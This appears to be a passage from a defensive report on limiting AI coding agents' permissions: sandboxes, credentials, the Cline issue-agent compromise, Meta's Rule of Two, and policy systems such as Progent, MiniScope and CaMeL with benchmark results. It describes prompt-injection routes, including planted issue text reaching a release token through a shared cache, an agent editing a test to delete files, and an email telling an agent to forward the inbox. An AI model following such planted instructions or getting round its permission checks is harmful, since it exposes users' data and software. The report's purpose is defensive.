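| Allow a program with a wildcard | Everything the program can do | If the program runs scripts, the rule amounts to allowing a shell |
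| Deny a command | The command as written | Another program may be able to do the same thing |

OpenAI uses the second kind of rule for its own engineers. One rule lets Codex view and list pull requests without approval, but not merge them. Another lets it inspect Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, but not change anything. Inspection can still reveal stored passwords if the engineer's credential allows it, so the credential's permissions must be narrow too.

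A rule restricts only the command the agent requests, not what that command does once it starts. Suppose a developer allows an agent to run a project's tests, which are files the agent can usually edit. A deceived agent could edit a test so that it deletes files, then run it with the permitted command. Removing Python and Node from the allow list wouldn't prevent this, because the test program starts them itself.

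Deny rules can miss other ways of doing the same thing. If a user blocks a download program, a Python script can still make the same web request. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for network limits that don't depend on the command's text. *Sandboxing*, in the documentation for the coding tool Zed, likewise says permission rules are of limited use when an agent runs a complicated script.

A sandbox controls where a command can connect but not whether the action is wise, so rules are still useful inside one. For example, a developer may want to approve every push to a shared repository, even though the repository's address is on the allowed list. Claude Code still asks for approval if the user has saved a rule requiring it. A deny rule can also stop a mistake by the agent, since an agent that makes a mistake usually has no reason to disguise the command.

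### Which credentials should an agent hold?

A sandbox doesn't limit what a credential permits. If a sandboxed agent can contact a hosting company and holds a token that can delete storage there, it can delete the storage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take.

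Production credentials shouldn't be in the agent's environment unless its job requires them. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so users have to name the files and environment variables (values that programs inherit when they start) it should hide. In the cloud version of Codex, a set-up step can use the network and any secrets it needs to install software. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

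If a command needs a credential, Claude Code can give the command a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token only in requests to addresses the user has chosen. A deceived agent therefore can't reveal the token but can still use it at those addresses. Masking the PocketOS token would not have prevented the deletion if the user had chosen the hosting company's address.

The token's rights therefore need limiting too. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent's machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. The user's GitHub credential stays on Anthropic's servers, where a proxy adds it to permitted requests and rejects attempts to delete branches. Anthropic said at launch that the proxy could check that the agent was pushing only to its assigned branch. But according to the current documentation, the repository's protection rules on GitHub determine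 which branches the agent can push to, so a project that wants to protect its main branch needs to set those rules.

Giving a token a short lifetime protects against its use after theft more than against misuse through the agent. Cline's stolen npm token still worked eight days after Khan published the weakness. If it had expired after an hour, the thief would have needed to steal another. But an attacker who controls an agent can still use its token while the token is valid.

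Software publishers can avoid storing a token by using trusted publishing, which relies on the release job's identity. Cline now does this on npm. Its releases also carry a signed record of the source code and the job that produced them, so users can check where a version came from. This doesn't help if an attacker gets code into the release job, because that code could then publish under the job's identity.

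Test and release versions should be published under separate identities. Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly versions under a different publisher on the two extension marketplaces and as a different package on npm. A stolen nightly credential could then have harmed people who installed nightly versions, but not the much larger group using regular releases.

### The Cline job before and after

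Cline removed its issue agent completely, so the repaired job is partly a plan for any future one. The table combines the changes Cline made with those Khan advised.

| | Before | After | Link it would have broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell, file editing and web access | No agent now; any replacement would have read-only tools and no shell | From planted text to code running on the job's machine |
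| Who can trigger the agent | Any GitHub user | Nobody, because the job is gone | From a stranger's issue to the agent |
| Job's GitHub token | Read code, write to issues | Gone with the job | None, because the route to the release job did not need this token |
| Cache | Nightly release job loaded shared files | No cache in jobs with publishing credentials | From the issue job to the release job |
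| Publishing credential | Long-lived npm token | No stored npm token; npm checks the release job's identity | From a stolen token to an unauthorised release |
| Test and release identities | Nightly credentials could publish regular versions | Separate identities, as Khan advised | From the nightly job to regular users |
| Revoking a credential | Staff checked a management page | Staff test the credential itself | From the exposed token to the February release |

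Removing the shell would have been the best single fix, because all the later steps depended on running code. Cline's post-mortem doesn't list separate identities among the changes.

Restricting who can trigger the agent offers limited protection. Even if only maintainers could start it, they would still point it at issues written by strangers, and the planted text would reach the model. A sandbox that allows only listed domains might not have helped in Khan's test either, because the planted package came from GitHub, which an agent working on GitHub issues might well have permission to reach.

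### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can look for dangerous combinations of permissions before an attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, offers a simple test based on three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent only two of these in a session. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers agents that change or delete data without sending it out.

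Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties. Its developer could remove the third by letting it draft replies but not send them.

The security company Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but not enough. It objects that requiring human interaction shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Anthropic's experiment supports this objection, since testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. The exception for supervised agents therefore gives much weaker protection than removing one of the properties.

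The rule can also make an agent with two properties look safer than it is. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two "Safe", but an agent that reads strangers' messages and can edit a public website could deface the site without having any private data. The rule's stated aim is to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It isn't designed to prevent accidents either, and an agent that reads only trusted text can still delete a production database by mistake.

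Cline's set-up shows how hard the rule can be to apply. The issue agent read untrusted text and could change things, but the code it read was public and its GitHub token had limited permissions. A developer who overlooked the Anthropic key could have concluded that the agent had only two of the three properties. The nightly release job held sensitive credentials and could publish software, but it wasn't supposed to process untrusted input. Each job could seem to pass on its own, but the cache they shared gave an attacker all three properties. Developers therefore need to apply the rule to each agent and also to everything that jobs share, including caches, files and databases.

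## What does least privilege cost, and can it be automated?

Software can work out much of what an agent needs for a request and block the rest. This stopped most prompt injections in tests, but it can also stop legitimate work. In a comparison of five such systems, one left the agent's task completion rate unchanged, and another lowered it by 35 percentage points.

### Why can't a developer list the permissions in advance?

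Researchers can tell which permissions a conventional program needs by reading its code, and they have measured excess permissions in serverless applications this way. An agent has no fixed code to read. Christodorescu and colleagues write that an agent in effect creates a new program for each request, and that requests often leave out details needed to decide what the agent should be allowed to do.

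When the user makes a second request, text the model has already read could influence any new permissions it proposes. Clearing the model's input and starting again from the new request is secure, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

Existing permission systems often limit which kinds of operation an agent can perform, but not the values it can use in them. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access to an account without sharing the password. The app receives "scopes", each covering a kind of operation, such as making transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that splitting scopes more finely won't solve the problem, because a task requires an operation with particular values. For example, a scope that allows transfers can't restrict the app to paying this month's rent to a particular landlord. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*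 (2026), three common frameworks for building agents control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorise the values in each call.

Access rules are even harder to apply to agents that work through a screen or browser. These agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click can open a message or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one remedy, a browser sandbox called ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the web requests that clicks produce. It needs website developers to provide information about what those requests mean, and predicting the right rules from what a user asks for remains an open problem.

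### How does Progent handle a request?

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model writes a policy for each request, listing the tools the agent may use and the values it may give them. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.

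| Step | What happens | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack | Adds reading email, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack, after approval |
| 2 | The agent looks up the user's Slack name | Limits Slack messages to that user, automatically |
| 3 | The agent reads 20 emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Stays the same, unless someone approves adding permission to send email |
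| 4 | The agent tries to forward the inbox | No rule allows this, so Progent blocks it |
| 5 | The agent posts the summary to Slack | A rule allows this, so the task succeeds |

After a tool call, the model can propose a new policy. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, compares it with the old one. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when:

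A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

Any other change needs approval because it gives the agent a new power. A deceived model can therefore request more permissions but can't grant them to itself.

The solver can't distinguish the expansions the user wants from the ones they don't, because both the useful expansion in step 1 and the harmful one in step 3 would come from text in an email. If Progent refused every expansion, the attack would fail, but the agent couldn't post the summary either. Someone has to tell the two apart, although Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

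With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. It had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On the ASB benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

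Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user, so the results don't show the value of the approval step. Most of the protection came from the first policy, written before the agent had read anything from outside. When Shi and colleagues kept that policy fixed, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness. That assumption may be optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

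Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. A planted email could still make the agent put false information in the Slack summary.

### Can a program find the smallest permission?

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the choice of permissions away from the model in assistants connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent first submits the calls it plans to make. MiniScope then looks up which OAuth scopes allow each call, finds the smallest sufficient set and asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. It holds the user's real credentials and adds them only to permitted calls.

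Finding the smallest set can be difficult because several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope treats it as an optimisation problem:

minimise the total cost of the chosen scopes, so that at least one of them allows each planned call

Zhu and colleagues weight each scope by the number of operations it allows. They also had language models choose scopes, using invented requests for ten real applications. Commercial models matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The commercial models usually chose enough access for the task, but often more than it needed. The solver made requests take only 1–6% longer.

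They also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Its advertised features were read-only, but its permissions included changing and deleting emails. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional permission to change and delete files. Such excess permissions are unnecessary whatever the user requests, so the companies could remove them before anyone uses the connector.

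What counts as "smallest" depends on the measure, however. Counting operations treats reading and deleting as equally serious, so a scope that allows two kinds of deletion looks smaller than one that allows ten kinds of reading. Zhu and colleagues say developers can use a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that there may be no single best answer, because two sets of scopes can each be enough for a task without either containing the other.

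MiniScope can't distinguish between calls within a scope, so an agent with permission to email Alice can also email an attacker. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit because asking users about every recipient could lead them to approve everything. They didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

### Can a design keep untrusted text away from decisions?

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* therefore describes six ways to limit what an agent can do, so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful effects.

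| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside text | Planted text can still change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A planted document can still cause a wrong answer about itself |
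| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The first model can't change its plan because of something in the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Planted text can still change the content the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The surrounding program removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't use details from the message |

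These limits can keep an agent from completing a task such as the request about Alice's email. That task requires Slack, but an agent that has to choose its tool calls before reading the email has no basis for including it. These patterns suit requests that state the whole job, such as "send today's schedule to my boss". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications. For a software engineering agent, one of the most open-ended, they recommend only the dual LLM pattern.

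CaMeL, which Google Research released in 2025, implements the "code, then execute" pattern. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. When the program needs information from an email or file, a second model without tools extracts it. CaMeL runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the call may use values from those sources. For example, it could block a private document from being sent to an address taken from a stranger's message.

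*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences, such as removing unneeded tools or marking outside text as data, and completes only modestly fewer tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds that CaMeL's use of Python is a weakness, because some Python features make it hard to prove where information can go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

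### What did an independent comparison find?

An attack test counts an attack as failed if the model ignores the planted instruction, even if the agent's permissions would have allowed the attack. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the permissions themselves. It used 97 AgentDojo tasks to generate 10,471 tests of whether a defence would allow a particular call at a particular point. Some calls were necessary or reasonable for the task, but most were not.

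They gave unneeded calls a weight from 1, for a reversible action such as reading the user's own data, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score is:

unneeded access left open = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls tested

Besides Progent and CaMeL, they tested Claude Code's auto mode, Permission Assistant and AC4A. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether each call should go ahead, while AC4A has a model write one access policy for the whole task. All five systems used Claude Sonnet 5 in the results below.

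| System | Unneeded access left open | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

An agent can have stricter permissions and still complete almost as many tasks. Progent and AC4A left about the same amount of unneeded access open, but the task completion rate fell by 35 percentage points with AC4A and didn't fall with Progent. Progent's policies also tighten as a task proceeds. When Sharma and colleagues counted every point at which the agent could make a call, Progent left only 3.4% of unneeded access open.

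In one task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and update a rent payment to 1,200. Permission Assistant allowed the correct amount and refused the wrong ones. Progent and AC4A allowed the correct amount but would also have accepted payments of 0 and 0.01. CaMeL refused every amount, including the correct one, so the payment was not updated. This was probably because the new rent came from a file that an attacker could have written, which is a reasonable concern.

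Choosing the right tools isn't enough to protect the payment. A list of exactly the tools each task needs, with no limits on the values passed to them, left 35.5% of unneeded access open. An ideal list that also fixed those values left 0.2% open, but Sharma and colleagues built it from the benchmark's own answers, which a real system doesn't have.

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to stop destructive or unauthorised actions, not every unnecessary call, so its 30.1% is not as poor a result as it looks. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't test it on calls that Claude declined to make.

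The other four systems' scores for unneeded access are too close to rank, because their margins of error overlap. Sharma and colleagues also used their own rules to label 73% of the tests, because the benchmark could confirm only the rest. They couldn't show that tighter permissions stopped more attacks, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence. Progent's large improvement with GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks it would stop on a current model, but it still limits what the agent can do if a newer attack succeeds.

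### Can an attacker mislead the policy writer?

Writing policies by hand takes expertise, and people make mistakes. Progent reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero with hand-written rules, but Shi and colleagues wrote them with extra knowledge about which tools to trust. A company can write a policy by hand for an agent with a fixed job, but it can't write a new one each time an employee asks for something different.

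A model can write policies quickly, but planted text may influence it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver now detects any such change, so the remaining danger is that someone approves it. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on the policy writer, again with every expansion approved, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but a determined outsider might find better attacks than the defence's developers did.

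Limiting an agent's permissions before it reads any outside text avoids part of this risk. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts which permissions a task will need without seeing the code repository or any tool output, and the surrounding program uses the prediction to set the limit. Any agents that the first agent passes work to can receive only permissions within that limit. The drawback is that the model has to predict what a repair will need before anyone has looked at the fault.

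The policy writer can also make mistakes even when there is no attacker. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests with identical input, the five systems gave the same answer only 91–98% of the time. All four systems they tried with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, allowed a smaller share of the required calls. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore get more wrongful refusals.

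### Do refusals drive people back to broad permissions?

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can interrupt many tasks, because a single refusal may stop a whole task. If a system wrongly refuses 2% of calls, independently of one another, about 18% of ten-call tasks will include at least one wrongful refusal. An agent can sometimes find another way to finish, but a user who is interrupted several times a day has a reason to switch the system off.

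Approval requests add to the burden. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope, between 18% and 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. For one simulated user, MiniScope required a quarter as many confirmations as a system that asked about each operation separately. But simulated users don't get tired or annoyed, and none of these evaluations followed people using the systems for their own work, so they can't show how many people would go back to broad permissions. The habits of server administrators and coding-agent users suggest that many would.

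*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate authorization systems for agents. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. These measures matter because users may turn off a system that gets in their way and lose its protection, even if it blocked every attack in the laboratory.

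Clearer explanations of why access was refused could make people less likely to grant too much. Shen and colleagues built a tool called SECLOG, which analyses a program's code to find places where it refuses access without recording a useful explanation. Across ten server applications, it suggested 380 new log messages and improved 550 existing ones. The researchers reported 114 of the messages to the developers, who had accepted 70 by the time of publication. In a test with administrators, better messages cut over-granting from 27 cases to one and helped them find the problem 64.2% faster.

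Their other tool, Multiview, suggests the repair itself. It tries different changes to a server's settings, looks for the smallest grant that would fix the problem in each case, and shows what else each change would allow. An administrator can compare, for example, opening one folder with adding someone to a group. In Shen and colleagues' study of 20 people, Multiview reduced insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0% and cut the time needed for a fix by 62.0%. It also diagnosed 89 of 112 real cases, which are usually harder than problems chosen for a study.

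These results come from servers, not agents, but when an agent's policy blocks a call, a similar system could offer to allow one recipient or folder instead of a whole tool. The user would still have to decide whether the agent should make the call at all, because even the smallest permission that makes an attacker's request work is too much.

### What do official bodies ask for?

On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance published jointly with America's National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance recommends that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems,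 and that they use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

This advice is not legally required, and it is much stricter than common practice. Many developers let agents run almost any command, and some connect them to live customer databases.

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in February 2026, proposes a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. The NIST centre behind it produces example designs using commercially available products, so the project would lead to guidance, not binding rules. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled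 for November 2026.
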